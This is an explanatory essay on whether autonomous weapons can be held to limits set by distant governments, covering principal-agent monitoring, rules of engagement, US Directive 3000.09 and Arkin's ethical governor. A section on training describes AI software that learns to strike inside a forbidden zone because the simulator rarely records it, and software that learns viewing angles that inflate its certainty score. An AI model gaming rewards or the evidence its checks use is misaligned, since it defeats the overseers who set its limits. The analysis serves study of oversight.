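# Whether autonomous weapons can be kept within limits set by distant political authorities

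## What delegating force at a distance involves

A president or cabinet decides whether to use force and sets limits on it (whom to attack, where, when, and how much harm to civilians to accept), but officers and soldiers far away usually carry out the attack. Autonomous weapons, which can choose and strike targets after a person has switched them on, add another step between the political decision and the attack. Soldiers, lawyers, engineers and diplomats disagree about whether political limits still hold when these weapons are used.

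In a hypothetical case, a government at war permits strikes on enemy air-defence radars but forbids them within 20 kilometres of the border with a neutral neighbour, because it fears drawing that neighbour into the war. Its air force launches a dozen small drones that circle over an area, search for radar emissions and dive on the source. The enemy jams radio signals there, so from about ten minutes after launch nobody can send the drones an order or see what their sensors pick up. An hour later the drones attack. Such weapons predate the current debate. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Just Security, 2026) gives the example of Israel's Harpy, which could detect, attack and destroy radar emitters from the early 1990s.

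### Principals and agents

In economics, a principal delegates a task and sets its limits, and an agent carries it out. Here the government is the principal. The air force is its agent, the squadron commander is the air force's agent, and the drone is last in the chain. The firm that built the drone is also an agent, because the government depends on it for a weapon that performs as the contract requires.

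Delegation causes problems first because the agent knows things that the principal does not. The squadron commander knows how badly the drones navigated under last week's jamming, and the manufacturer knows how often the seeker, the sensor that homes in on a target, confused an airport radar with a military one in trials. The minister who approved the strikes may know neither, and the manufacturer has little reason to disclose the seeker's errors. According to Just Security, defence contractors often describe their products in whatever terms win contracts, even when this leaves military users less clear about what they have bought.

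Hidden action is a separate difficulty. The principal cannot watch the agent at work, and the next morning sees only a crater, not the choice that led to it. Both difficulties would matter much less if principal and agent wanted the same things, because the agent would then use its private knowledge, and act when unobserved, as the principal would wish. Their aims often differ. The squadron commander wants the pilots who fly in behind the drones to come home, and a radar 12 kilometres from the border threatens them. The government wants the neighbour to stay out of the war. Both aims are reasonable, but they point to different decisions about the radar.

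In *Secret Agent Man*, published by War on the Rocks, Adam Elkus argues that the right way to think about armed machines is as a problem of delegation. He says the dispute over what "autonomy" means obscures the practical question of how much authority people are willing to give a program that acts for them. He compares this with the decision to send 18- and 19-year-olds into combat with rifles, where a commander asks whether they will do the job with acceptable military and ethical consequences. The comparison holds well for hidden information and hidden action, but less well for diverging aims.

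### A simple model of monitoring

Suppose that an agent gains *b* by breaking a limit. The principal monitors any given action with probability *m*, and monitoring, when it happens, exposes a breach with probability *q*. An agent whose breach comes to light loses *F*, which might stand for rank, liberty or a contract. The chance of exposure is *m* × *q*, so a breach costs the agent *m* × *q* × *F* on average. The agent complies when

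*m* × *q* × *F* ≥ *b*.

Take the invented values *b* = 10, *q* = 0.5 and *F* = 50. Then *q* × *F* is 25, so the principal has to monitor two actions in five (*m* = 0.4) for the expected loss to equal the gain. If distance makes breaches harder to recognise and *q* falls to 0.25, *m* must rise to 0.8. At *q* = 0.2 the principal has to monitor everything, and below that no amount of monitoring is enough. The principal can then only raise *F* or lower *b*, for instance by giving the squadron commander some other way to protect the pilots from that radar.

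The model assumes an agent who knows the odds, weighs them calmly and fears the penalty. Many soldiers obey limits because they believe in them, and some break them in panic without weighing anything. The inequality still helps explain why distance worries principals, because distance tends to lower both *m* and *q*. The political scientist Peter Feaver has compared a fuller version of this reasoning with the history of American civil-military relations.

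A drone that destroys itself on impact has no rank to lose and gains nothing from a breach. The inequality therefore applies only to the people who build, program and launch it. Monitoring a machine deters nothing, but it can reveal faults that engineers can correct in the next one.

Software can also diverge from its principal's aims, when the goal written into it differs from the one the principal had in mind. Elkus points out that a program that weighs its options against a goal may select an action its owners never wanted. A program that follows a fixed script can do even worse in a situation its designer did not foresee.

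### How commanders pass limits down

Armed forces had ways to pass limits down to their units long before they had autonomous weapons. One of these is rules of engagement, which are orders that state when, where and against whom units may use force. The ban on strikes within 20 kilometres of the border would reach the squadron as one of these rules.

Air-defence units also work under a weapons control status, a standing order that sets how freely they may fire. Wikipedia's *Weapons Tight* gives the NATO meanings. Under "weapons hold" a unit may fire only when it is under attack or has a formal order. Under "weapons tight" it may fire only at targets confirmed as hostile. Under "weapons free" it may fire at anything not positively identified as friendly. The burden of proof therefore changes with the status. An airliner that cannot answer an identity query because its transponder is broken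 may be attacked under "free", but under "tight" it is safe unless somebody wrongly confirms it as hostile.

According to the U.S. Air Force's *Point Defense of Air Bases* (2025), the commander in charge of air defence across a theatre may also delegate authority over weapons control status to the tactical level, as long as its use stays within the rules of engagement. Units keep the right to defend themselves whatever the status, but whether that right extends to defending others depends on further instructions.

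A superior can exercise positive control, following events and directing each action as it happens, or procedural control, setting rules in advance that the agent applies without a fresh order. NATO's airspace doctrine, *AJP-3.3.5*, uses the same terms for managing aircraft. Positive control there relies on surveillance, accurate identification and communications, and procedural control relies on common procedures and on blocks of airspace that open and close at stated times. NATO planners regard positive control as the better protection against accidents, but it takes more resources, and an enemy can disrupt it by jamming or cyberattack. Standing procedures are the backup. For example, an unmanned aircraft that loses its datalink flies a preprogrammed profile, which may have it circle while it tries to regain contact, continue to a diversion airfield or return to base.

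In the invented case, the drones pass from positive to procedural control about ten minutes after launch. After that, the political limit exists only as a line on a stored map and a list of radar emissions, so it depends entirely on how well people prepared them. The settings also determine the burden of proof for an attack. A drone operates under something close to "tight" if it attacks only emissions matching a list of enemy radars, but under "free" if it attacks every emission missing from a list of friendly radars, whatever status the air force has announced.

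### Which weapons are autonomous

Debate in the United States, and much of it elsewhere, uses the definitions in the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023). The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an ...". An engagement is the use of force against one particular target. A semi-autonomous weapon is one that its users intend to use only against individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. An operator-supervised weapon is an autonomous weapon designed to let an operator step in and stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable.

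Many writers describe weapons as having a human "in", "on" or "out of" the loop. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches these phrases to semi-autonomous, supervised and fully autonomous weapons respectively.

Whether a weapon is autonomous depends partly on what counts as selecting a target. The U.S. Department of Defense accepts a particular formation of tanks as a specific group, but not a general class such as a model of tank. An officer who sends a drone against the radar on a named hill has selected a target, but one who sends it against any radar of a certain type within a certain area has selected a class, and the drone's software chooses the target. The drones in the invented case are autonomous by this test. According to the news outlet Anews, the person who launches such a weapon may not know precisely which target it will strike, or when and where.

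Whether a weapon counts as autonomous depends on whether a person chooses its targets, not on how sophisticated it is or what it can do. A modern "fire and forget" missile homes in without guidance, but it counts as semi-autonomous because a person has identified the target. The Harpy of the 1990s was arguably autonomous, and an autonomous weapon need not use artificial intelligence at all. Anduril, an American arms maker, sells a drone called the Altius that can carry out a whole mission by itself, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final call on each target. Just Security concludes that users reportedly run a potentially autonomous weapon as a semi-autonomous one. The human decision then depends on settings and operating procedures, which a commander may be able to change faster than an engineer can redesign a drone. Supervision can be lost just as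 easily, because an operator whose link has failed cannot stop an engagement. A supervised weapon out of contact therefore works like an unsupervised one unless it is designed to hold fire.

Software that only recommends targets belongs in none of these categories. It sifts intelligence and proposes or ranks targets for a person, who then orders a strike with a separate weapon. The Pentagon relied on this distinction when it said in 2026 that its AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets" (NDTV, *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*). The worry with such software is that a person with a long list and little time may merely agree with the recommendations instead of really choosing. With an autonomous weapon, no person reviews the particular target.

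### Four ways a limit fails

Suppose one of the drones destroys the radar 12 kilometres from the border, well inside the forbidden strip. The strike could have come about in four ways.

The squadron commander may have disobeyed by moving the line on the stored map to protect the pilots. In that case, the drone worked correctly and the commander was responsible for the breach. The monitoring model describes this kind of failure, and penalties can discourage it.

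Limits can also fail because somebody misunderstood an order. A minister might say "near the border", meaning 20 kilometres, and a staff officer might enter ten. A person who receives a vague order can ask what it means or guess from a knowledge of the politics, but a drone has only the number. The same kind of failure occurs when a civilian airport radar meets every listed criterion for an air-defence radar. The software applies the criteria correctly, but they don't capture what the government meant.

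A malfunction is another kind of failure. The line was in the right place, but false satellite signals threw off the drone's navigation, so it calculated that it was outside the strip. The Department of Defense lists many causes of failure in weapons, including coding errors, jamming, decoys, cyberattack and faulty interaction between people and machines. Some of these, especially decoys, overlap with misunderstanding, because a decoy works by meeting the criteria.

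Finally, the order may have been out of date. The strip was ten kilometres wide at launch, and the government doubled it while the drones were in the air and out of contact. Nobody disobeyed or misunderstood the order, and no part failed. Just Security gives a related example, in which a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a particular tank formation that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered for cover. It is uncertain whether the original approval still covers a search for them one by one, and whether the commander who gave it would answer for an unlawful strike.

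Each failure needs its own remedy, since punishment can't fix a stale order and better testing can't stop a commander from moving the line. Yet all four may look the same to officials in the capital, as a destroyed radar in the wrong place. This lowers *q* in the monitoring model for a commander who can plausibly blame the navigation system. A flight record would raise *q* again, provided it survives when the drone destroys itself as designed.

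Official definitions can blur the difference too. The U.S. Department of Defense defines an "unintended engagement" chiefly as the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target. If the squadron commander's intention is what counts, the strike he arranged by moving the line was intended, even though the government had forbidden it.

People who accept all of this still disagree about autonomous weapons. Some hold that a machine will keep to a programmed limit more strictly than a soldier keeps to an order, because it has no fear, anger or ambition. Others hold that limits depend less on the weapon than on the chain of command, whose members decide how, when, where and why to use it and answer for the result. Sceptics hold that machines will exceed limits set from afar, because no one can foresee everything a weapon will encounter and no one may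 be able to reach it in time.

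## The view that machines can be held to limits more tightly than soldiers

*Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, by the roboticist Ronald Arkin of the Georgia Institute of Technology, lists common explanations for why soldiers commit war crimes, including revenge after heavy losses, pressure for a high body count and pleasure in the power to kill. Arkin calls being human "the weakest point in the kill chain", the sequence of steps from finding a target to destroying it.

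On this view, a weapon has no career and no friends to avenge, so its gain from a breach (*b* in the monitoring model) is zero. It therefore meets the condition for compliance even without monitoring, and it hardly matters that distance makes monitoring harder.

Fear leads even well-meaning soldiers to break limits. A sentry who can't tell whether an approaching man is armed may shoot because he could be killed if he waits. Arkin argues that a robot could hold its fire in such cases, since a commander can accept its loss. He also thinks that machines could avoid "scenario fulfillment", in which people under stress distort new information to fit what they already expect. His example is the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

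Engineers can also build a limit into hardware. A timer can disarm a warhead 40 minutes after launch without any signal from headquarters or a satellite. A similar switch can disarm it whenever the navigation system places the drone inside the forbidden strip, although this works only as well as the navigation does. Software can apply a stored rule to the hundredth attack exactly as it did to the first, and log the position, sensor readings and rule behind each one. Arkin suggests that robots working beside soldiers could report human breaches too, and that their presence might make breaches rarer, which would raise *m* for people.

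Arkin expects machines to break the laws of war less often than soldiers do, at first only in narrow, well-defined situations, though he does not expect them to behave perfectly. He says such machines will come "not soon and not easily", and he supports a moratorium until the technology meets international standards.

### The ethical governor

Arkin proposes enforcing limits with an "ethical governor", a program that checks each attack before the robot can carry it out. *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems* (Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, 2012) describes it as a bolt-on component between the robot's control software and the machinery that fires its weapons. The name comes from the device that keeps a steam engine within safe bounds.

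When the control software proposes an attack, the governor turns sensor data, maps and mission instructions into statements about the situation, such as "the target is within a permitted zone" or "the target is near a medical facility". It then checks these statements against two sets of rules. Prohibitions come from the laws of war and the rules of engagement, and any one that applies blocks the attack. Obligations come from the rules of engagement, and at least one must apply before the attack can go ahead.

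If an attack passes both checks, the governor searches the available weapons, firing patterns and release positions for a combination likely to destroy the target with little harm to civilians. It blocks the attack if every combination would do too much harm for a target of that importance. In short, the robot may fire only if

*D* and *O* and *C*, and not *P*,

where *D* means that the robot has identified the target with enough certainty, *O* that at least one obligation applies, *C* that the expected civilian harm is acceptable, and *P* that at least one prohibition applies.

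Most rules on force tell soldiers what they may attack. Arkin's design is stricter because it blocks attacks that are allowed but not required. In an interview with the Italian foundation Fondazione Bassetti, he said he starts with a robot that may never fire by itself, then adds only cases in which a commander has obliged it to fire and existing technology can recognise the situation. Someone is therefore accountable for each case in which the robot may fire.

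In the invented case, a drone with a governor picks up the radar 12 kilometres from the border and its control software proposes a dive. The radar is on the target list, so an obligation to attack applies, but the governor blocks the attack because the prohibition on the strip also applies. The governor would also block an attack on an unlisted transmitter 40 kilometres from the border, because no obligation requires that attack, even though nothing forbids it. In each case the governor reports the block to the drone's planning software and, if there is a link, to the operator.

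### What Arkin's team built

Arkin and his colleagues built a prototype of the governor and tested it in MissionLab, a program for planning and simulating robot missions. In one test, a simulated drone found enemy fighters at a funeral in a cemetery, inside a zone where attacks were permitted. The control software was set to attack any enemy it identified, but the governor matched the cemetery to a rule protecting cultural landmarks and blocked the attack.

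The scenario was loosely based on a 2006 event in which the American military declined to bomb a group of Taliban at a funeral, so the governor reproduced a decision that people had already made. The test shows that the logic works when the governor is given correct facts, but recognising a fighter or a cemetery is harder. Arkin and colleagues assumed that robots would eventually identify targets accurately, but acknowledged in 2012 that existing technology could not do this in most situations.

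Another component, the responsibility advisor, makes operators read and accept the rules before a mission. When Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009) wrote *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, they had only partially implemented it. They tested it in two scenarios with an experimenter playing an untrained user, and it displayed the right obligations and prohibitions. They did not yet know whether operators who used it followed the laws of war more often than those who did not.

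Arkin calls the work "baby-steps" and says it offers nothing ready for the field. He told Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, that he didn't know whether the Pentagon would ever use it. The U.S. Army had funded it with a three-year, $300,000 grant, far less than his earlier defence grants. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) says the governor generally gets credit as the first working example of software that reasons explicitly about ethics. Its designers later rebuilt it to monitor conversations between Parkinson's patients and their caregivers, which suggests the design is flexible but provides no evidence of how it would perform in weapons.

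### Weapons control status for machines

Even with a working governor, a commander would need a simple way to make it stricter or looser for each mission. *Machines Under Command*, an essay in The American Mind, a publication of the American think tank the Claremont Institute, argues that armed forces already have one in the statuses "hold", "tight" and "free". The essay would allow the most permissive statuses only where targets are easy to tell from civilians. In a declared conflict zone in the Taiwan Strait with little civilian shipping, autonomous weapons could operate under "tight" or even "free", because warships are large and easy to recognise. In the centre of Tehran, where fighters and civilians share the streets, the essay would impose "hold" and require a person to authorise each attack.

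The proposal has advantages. Officers already know the terms, and a particular commander sets each status. "Hold" could even be stricter for machines than for troops. Troops under "hold" may still fire in self-defence, but an expendable drone doesn't need that exception. The statuses also take effect before an attack, which suits fast weapons. In *Synthesized Command & Control*, Annett and Giordano (2026) argue that it is already far too late by the time a person is asked to approve a particular strike.

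However, weapons control status covers only part of what a government may want to limit. It sets the burden of proof about whether a target is hostile. The radar 12 kilometres from the border is plainly hostile, so a drone under "tight" could attack it unless a separate rule banned attacks in the strip. Under "hold", the drones in the invented case could not attack at all once they lost contact, because no one could authorise a strike. The government might be content with that, but the drones would be of little use to the squadron commander.

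### Errors without a motive

A weapon with no motive to disobey may still break a limit. Arkin's list of the causes of war crimes also includes unclear orders and poor training, which have close counterparts in machines.

Suppose that in every 200 attacks, soldiers break a limit deliberately in one and by mistake in two. A machine that never disobeys keeps to the limit more closely only if it errs in fewer than three. The argument that machines have no motive to disobey rules out deliberate breaches, but it doesn't show how often a machine will err, which has to be learned from trials and experience in combat.

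Punishment does not reduce that rate, so the government can only test the weapon more thoroughly, have engineers redesign it, or withdraw it. Penalizing the manufacturer may help, but only by making the company do one of these things.

Arkin's team built a form of automatic withdrawal into another prototype, the "ethical adaptor". It keeps a score that they call guilt, although they stress that the robot feels nothing. The score rises when an attack does more harm than the robot predicted, or when people criticise its conduct. As the score passes successive thresholds, the adaptor disables weapons, starting with the most destructive. At the maximum score, it disables all of them until people have reviewed the mission. In one simulation, a drone predicted that a bomb would harm no civilians, but the bomb killed two and badly damaged a building, so the score rose.

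The adaptor reacts only after the harm, and only if someone or something detects it. It would not restrain a drone that destroys itself in its first attack, though its reports might help the next one. The design also multiplies the score by a factor that can be lower for important missions, so the same two deaths may count for less in a more important mission. Arkin and colleagues chose the numbers arbitrarily for the demonstration, but somebody would have to set them for a real weapon.

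Consistency can also make errors worse. If the stored map shows a strip of 10 kilometres instead of 20, all twelve drones will make the same mistake, whereas one of twelve pilots might remember the briefing and ask. Defense One (2015) warned that even autonomous weapons that outperform people most of the time would sometimes fail in different and perhaps unexpected ways. A government can't assume that the safeguards it developed for human mistakes will catch such failures.

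A fixed rule does not guarantee a consistent result. *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) objects that the governor can apply its rules only after something has classified the situation correctly, which is very hard where fighters wear no uniform. The software that decides who is a civilian may classify two similar figures differently in different light, even if the rule against attacking civilians never changes. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) says that AI-enabled military systems are non-deterministic and that their actions may not always be predictable. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the American advocacy group ARI, adds that autonomy is most useful in conditions such as lost communications, where the weaknesses of current AI models are also most dangerous.

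### When training rewards the wrong thing

In 2009, Arkin and colleagues kept opaque forms of machine learning out of the components that apply the rules. They allowed only changes that a person could inspect, and no changes during a mission. If designers train more of a weapon's software than this, the weapon can end up with something very like aims of its own.

Suppose engineers train the drones' attack software in a simulator. The software gains 10 points for each radar it destroys and loses 50 for each recorded strike inside the forbidden strip. But the simulator's map is crude, so it records only one in ten of these strikes. Destroying a radar inside the strip then gains 10 points and loses an average of 5. Training favours the behaviour that scores best, so it will tend to produce drones that attack inside the strip.

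The monitoring model describes this exactly, with *b* = 10, *m* × *q* = 0.1 and *F* = 50, but here the gains and penalties shape behaviour during training. That behaviour has formed by the time the drone flies, so closer monitoring in the field won't deter it. The engineers rewarded a high score as a proxy for what the government wanted, but at the border the highest-scoring behaviour was not what the government wanted.

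*Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) holds that principal-agent theory can describe delegation to AI systems even though they lack consciousness and intentions. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) adds that an AI agent may keep learning after its principal has delegated authority to it. The software used in an attack may then differ from the version that passed testing. Commanders can prevent this by freezing the software before each mission, but then it can't adapt to a new kind of jamming until the next mission.

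A separate governor helps because it blocks a forbidden attack whatever led the control software to propose it. This protection weakens if the learned software can influence the evidence the governor relies on. Arkin's team suggested that a robot uncertain about a target could manoeuvre to improve its identification. A program trained to do this might instead learn which viewing angle produces the highest certainty score, even when the object is a civilian airport radar.

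Another possible remedy, discussed in *Governing AI Agents* (2025), is to train AI agents to be uncertain about what their principal wants, so that they are more likely to ask. Drones out of contact have nobody to ask, but they could hold their fire when in doubt if the government were willing to miss some real targets.

### A weapon that never refuses

Even if a weapon does exactly what its operator orders, the attack might be unlawful. ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* gives the example of a fire-and-forget missile that homes in on a radar, which might be on the roof of a school or a hospital.

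Soldiers must obey only lawful orders, and their refusal can protect limits against both their commander and their government. If a government bans attacks in a certain area and a squadron commander orders one there, a pilot who knows about the ban can refuse. The pilot can also refuse if the government itself orders an unlawful attack. A drone that carries out every order offers neither protection. In practice, whoever loads its mission data controls it, and that is usually someone much closer to the drone than the minister who set the limit.

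Soldiers do not reliably refuse improper orders. Arkin's team based its second test scenario for the responsibility advisor on video of an American Apache helicopter firing on three insurgents who were planting a bomb. The helicopter killed two and wounded the third, and someone then told the pilot to kill the wounded man. The researchers thought this was probably a breach of proper conduct and included the scenario to keep anyone from repeating it with a drone.

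They also thought that a robot should refuse unethical orders, and the governor is their attempt to make that possible. States that want the same thing have made a promise that is hard to reconcile with it. *‘I’m afraid I can’t do that’*, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, reports that 54 countries signed a declaration that autonomous weapons would always operate within a responsible human chain of command and control. The article calls this a "catch-22", because a weapon that can reject an unlawful order is not fully under its commanders' control. A government could partly resolve the conflict by fixing the lawful limits in advance and having the weapon obey every order within them, but it would then have to decide who may change those limits.

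Arkin and colleagues proposed different rules for stopping an attack and for forcing one. A single operator could stop the robot immediately. To make it fire despite a prohibition, two people would have to authorise the override separately, ideally the operator and their immediate superior. The system would then notify military lawyers and international authorities. The researchers also considered leaving out the power to force an attack, so that an override could only prevent firing.

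These safeguards would be less effective at enforcing the forbidden strip than the laws of war, because the operator and the squadron commander might both want to protect the same pilots, and neither represents the government. They might not even need an override, since staff enter the strip for each mission with the other mission data, and the commander could move the line before launch. The government could allow only an official in the capital to move it, for instance by having the drones accept only a map with the ministry's electronic signature. But then the squadron could not correct a mistaken map, or widen the strip in an emergency, without reaching the ministry.

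Senior officials can also change the policies that set requirements for designers. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the US secretary of defense to update the directive on autonomous weapons within 90 days and to review it every year. ARI wants Congress to set a legal minimum for human involvement in lethal attacks that the department could not revise on its own.

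An interviewer for Fondazione Bassetti asked Arkin about the temptation to switch the limits off. Arkin replied that a commander could do so, just as a commander can order troops to act unethically. He was not very worried, because there should be a clear line of responsibility, and anyone who used the altered system would be committing a war crime. That can deter a commander who expects to be caught and prosecuted.

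## The view that the chain of command keeps the limits

Many officers and defence scholars think that people control a weapon mainly through what they do before it fires. Engineers design it to respect limits, testers try to make it fail, and instructors train the crews who will launch it. Staff officers then plan each mission with legal advice, and a commander decides whether to use the weapon and answers for the result. In *A Human-Centric Framework*, a US Army War College study, Deveraux (2026) argues that humans are therefore always in control of autonomous weapons. He quotes Joseph Chapa, a US Air Force officer, who says that whether there is a human in the loop "depends upon where we draw the loop". For a drone out of contact, the loop includes nobody if it covers only the last seconds before impact, but dozens of people if it begins when a cabinet permits the strikes.

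In *Maintaining Command and Control (C2) of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Cherry and Johnson, two officers who taught law at the US Naval War College, compare an autonomous system with a platoon of US Marines. A commander gives the platoon a mission and explains its purpose, and the Marines decide how to carry it out within the laws of war, the rules of engagement and their unit's procedures. An autonomous system also works within boundaries that people have set. They conclude that existing law and responsible military practice provide enough command and control.

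### The path of one limit

In the invented case, the cabinet imposes the ban on strikes within 20 kilometres of the neutral border, and only the cabinet can relax it. The minister of defence passes the ban to the theatre commander, the officer in charge of all forces in the region.

The theatre commander turns the decision into a rule of engagement. Commanders may normally add to the restrictions they receive but not remove any. The theatre commander could widen the strip to 25 kilometres to allow for navigation errors, but would need the cabinet's permission to narrow it to 15.

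A targeting staff of analysts, planners and lawyers then decides what the air force may attack. For a raid by piloted aircraft, they can check whether each known radar is inside the strip or near a hospital. They can remove any radar from the list but can't add one inside the strip. For the drones, they approve types of radar and a search area, because nobody yet knows where all the radars are. A lawyer can check that the area stays clear of the strip, but can't examine a site that no one has found. In the United States, joint targeting doctrine governs this step. The Pentagon revised it in April 2026 without publishing the new version, according to NDTV, so outsiders have trouble checking how the step now works.

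The air force's mission order names the search area, the time window and the weapon. Planners can tighten the limit by drawing a smaller area or picking another weapon. Deptula, a retired US Air Force general, gives an example in *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons* from his time commanding the force that patrolled the no-fly zone over northern Iraq. Iraqi forces had placed anti-aircraft weapons next to sites protected by the laws of war. He ordered attacks with inert bombs, which carry no explosive, and so destroyed weapons he could not lawfully have attacked with ordinary bombs. He thinks existing law and control measures can govern autonomous weapons too.

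The squadron's staff load the border line, the radar types and the time limit into the drones. They may shorten the search but have no authority to narrow the strip.

After the attack, the squadron reports what the drones hit. Any commander who reads the report can tighten the rules for the units below, and the cabinet can widen the strip or withdraw the drones. These steps can't undo the destruction of the radar, and the squadron writes the first account of its own conduct.

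### Directive 3000.09

American policy deals mostly with the early part of this chain, when officials decide which weapons to build and field. Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, writes in CNAS's *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021) that by 2009 weapon designers were asking the Pentagon how much autonomy it would allow. The Pentagon answered in November 2012 with Directive 3000.09. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the directive's stated aim was "to minimize the probability and consequences of failures" that could lead to unintended engagements.

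The Pentagon revised the directive in January 2023. Michael Horowitz, the official who presented the revision, called it "not a major policy change", according to Breaking Defense, and said that the directive does not prohibit any particular weapon. The update that the White House ordered in June 2026 should ensure that autonomous weapons operate within the chain of command, according to Small Wars Journal (2026).

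The U.S. Department of Defense requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Weapons must also complete each attack within the time and area that the commander intended, or else stop or get further instructions from an operator. The 2012 text, as CNAS quotes it, mentioned time but not area, so the current one covers limits such as the forbidden strip more directly. A drone out of contact can only stop, which Deveraux takes to mean that it must destroy itself or return to base. He points out that this puts an extra burden on units that need such weapons precisely because communications are poor.

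Testers must try each weapon in realistic conditions against opponents who adapt, and must look for behaviour that its designers did not anticipate. Most new autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials at two stages. Before formal development, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the weapon. They check the design, the test plans and a preliminary legal review. Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment takes the place of the under secretary for research and engineering on the panel. The three officials look for evidence that the weapon has performed well in tests, that its crews have adequate training, and that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it goes wrong. Because the under secretaries are civilians appointed by the president,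 political officials have a say in the weapon's design long before anyone sets limits for a particular war.

Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this senior review. Operator-supervised weapons that protect bases, crewed ships and vehicles from sudden or massed attack are also exempt, as long as they target objects and not people. The same condition applies to the exemption for supervised weapons that defend drones and other uncrewed vehicles. Weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as jamming, don't need the review either. The directive doesn't cover mines or cyber weapons. The drones in the invented case would need both approvals, since they attack without supervision. If the military need is urgent, however, any reviewing official may ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the requirement.

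### Deveraux's rules for using the weapons

Deveraux thinks the directive gives developers a clear path but offers commanders little help deciding when to use an autonomous weapon. He proposes rules on certification, authority, restrictions and accountability, and applies them to several imagined missions, including an attack on rocket launchers and command posts deep in enemy territory.

The headquarters in his example has too few aircraft and sensors to watch every place these targets might be. It watches some areas itself and assigns others to autonomous weapons, which search and attack without further approval. Planners could program the weapons to look for the shape of a rocket pod, or for tents with heavy radio emissions.

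Certification means the planners have trained and qualified in using such weapons. Deveraux suggests a course of classroom work and simulated missions, like the one for soldiers who direct artillery and air strikes. He also wants one organisation to be responsible for the training and doctrine. The Pentagon may be moving towards this. Myers and Tucker (2026) report in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* that each armed service will set up its own component of the new command.

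Standing orders would state who may release the weapons. Deveraux would let a division or a joint task force release the most controversial ones, which operate deep in enemy territory, and let a brigade or even a battalion release others. He warns against reserving the decision for the secretary of war or a theatre commander, because forces would then seldom use the weapons.

Planners would set restrictions using a checklist that covers flight paths, attack areas and how long a weapon may operate without contact. In this mission, they might limit the search to suspected enemy areas and to the hours when friendly aircraft are most exposed. Weapons that found no targets would return or destroy themselves.

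Accountability depends on reports and investigations. Deveraux suggests a database of mishaps like the one the Pentagon keeps for aviation, so that designers and trainers as well as commanders can learn from them. This would be hard in his own example, because he expects many of the strikes to go unobserved. If the tents belonged to a field hospital with a busy radio room, the headquarters might learn of the mistake only from an enemy accusation, which it might not believe. In the monitoring model, *m* and *q* would both be low in the missions where the weapons have the most freedom.

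### Weapons that found their own targets

Supporters of this view also argue that armed forces have trusted weapons to find targets for more than eighty years. In May 1943 the United States first used the Mk-24, an air-dropped torpedo known as "Fido", against German submarines. Hydrophones (underwater microphones) around its middle picked up a submarine's sound, and the torpedo steered towards it. In 1945 the US Navy used the Bat, a glide bomb that homed in on ships by radar.

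Later weapons chose among several possible targets. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American artillery fired shells that each released two submunitions on parachutes. Each submunition scanned a circle about 150 metres across and attacked a vehicle if it detected one. Deveraux reports that they destroyed nearly 50 vehicles. CAPTOR, a mine the US Navy introduced in 1979, was designed to sit on the ocean floor and release a torpedo when it detected a hostile submarine. An anti-ship version of the Tomahawk missile, from the early 1980s, could search the whole area an enemy ship might have reached since the missile was launched.

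Designers and commanders restricted what autonomous weapons could attack, where and for how long. According to CNAS, these weapons compared each object with a library of approved targets and attacked only if they found a match. Their surroundings could also reduce the risk of hitting the wrong target. The CAPTOR mine ignored surface ships, there were no civilian vessels at the depths where it operated, and friendly submarines would know where the mines were.

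A rough calculation shows why the size of the search area matters. Suppose there are *d* civilian objects per square kilometre that resemble a target, and the weapon searches *A* square kilometres. If it mistakes each lookalike for a target with probability *p*, the average number of mistakes per search is

*d* × *A* × *p*.

With the invented values *d* = 0.05 and *p* = 0.02, an artillery submunition, which searched about 0.018 square kilometres, would make roughly one mistake in 55,000 searches. LOCAAS, a small flying weapon developed after the 1991 Gulf War to hunt mobile missile launchers, could search 62 square miles (about 160 square kilometres). With the same values, it would make one mistake in about six searches. For CAPTOR, *d* was close to zero, so a large area added little risk.

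The Pentagon never fielded LOCAAS, even though it had passed its tests. Work says leaders feared unintended engagements, especially when the weapon searched for longer or over a larger area. A data link could have helped, but it would have cost more and created new vulnerabilities. Work concludes from the decision that the American military will give up a promising weapon when it judges the risk too high.

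There is less evidence about weapons that search freely. Before a crew dropped a Mk-24 or fired the artillery shells, someone had already chosen a particular submarine or group of vehicles to attack, so the Pentagon would now call both weapons semi-autonomous. The Navy never used the anti-ship Tomahawk in combat, and it built CAPTOR for a war with the Soviet Union that never came. Such weapons remained rare partly out of caution, but also because, as Deveraux explains, they were expensive and commanders hesitated to use one on a target they might not find. Cheap drones largely remove the restraint that expense imposed.

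### What the chain can lose

In the invented case, the limit is passed on four times between the cabinet and the drones. If each handover is accurate 95 times in 100 and nobody corrects the errors, the right limit reaches the drones only about 81 times in 100. Supporters can reply that a long chain also gives people more chances to notice a mistake. If people correct half the errors at each step, the right limit gets through about 90 times in 100.

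Checks work best on things that staff can compare, such as coordinates. The government's reason for the limit is easier to lose. Suppose the neighbour sends technicians to repair an enemy radar 30 kilometres from the border. The ban doesn't cover the site, but killing the technicians could bring the neighbour into the war. Marines who knew the purpose of the ban might hold back, but the drones would attack. The comparison with a platoon is weakest here. Cherry and Johnson cite a British definition from 2018 that describes an autonomous system as "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", and the drones don't come close to meeting it.

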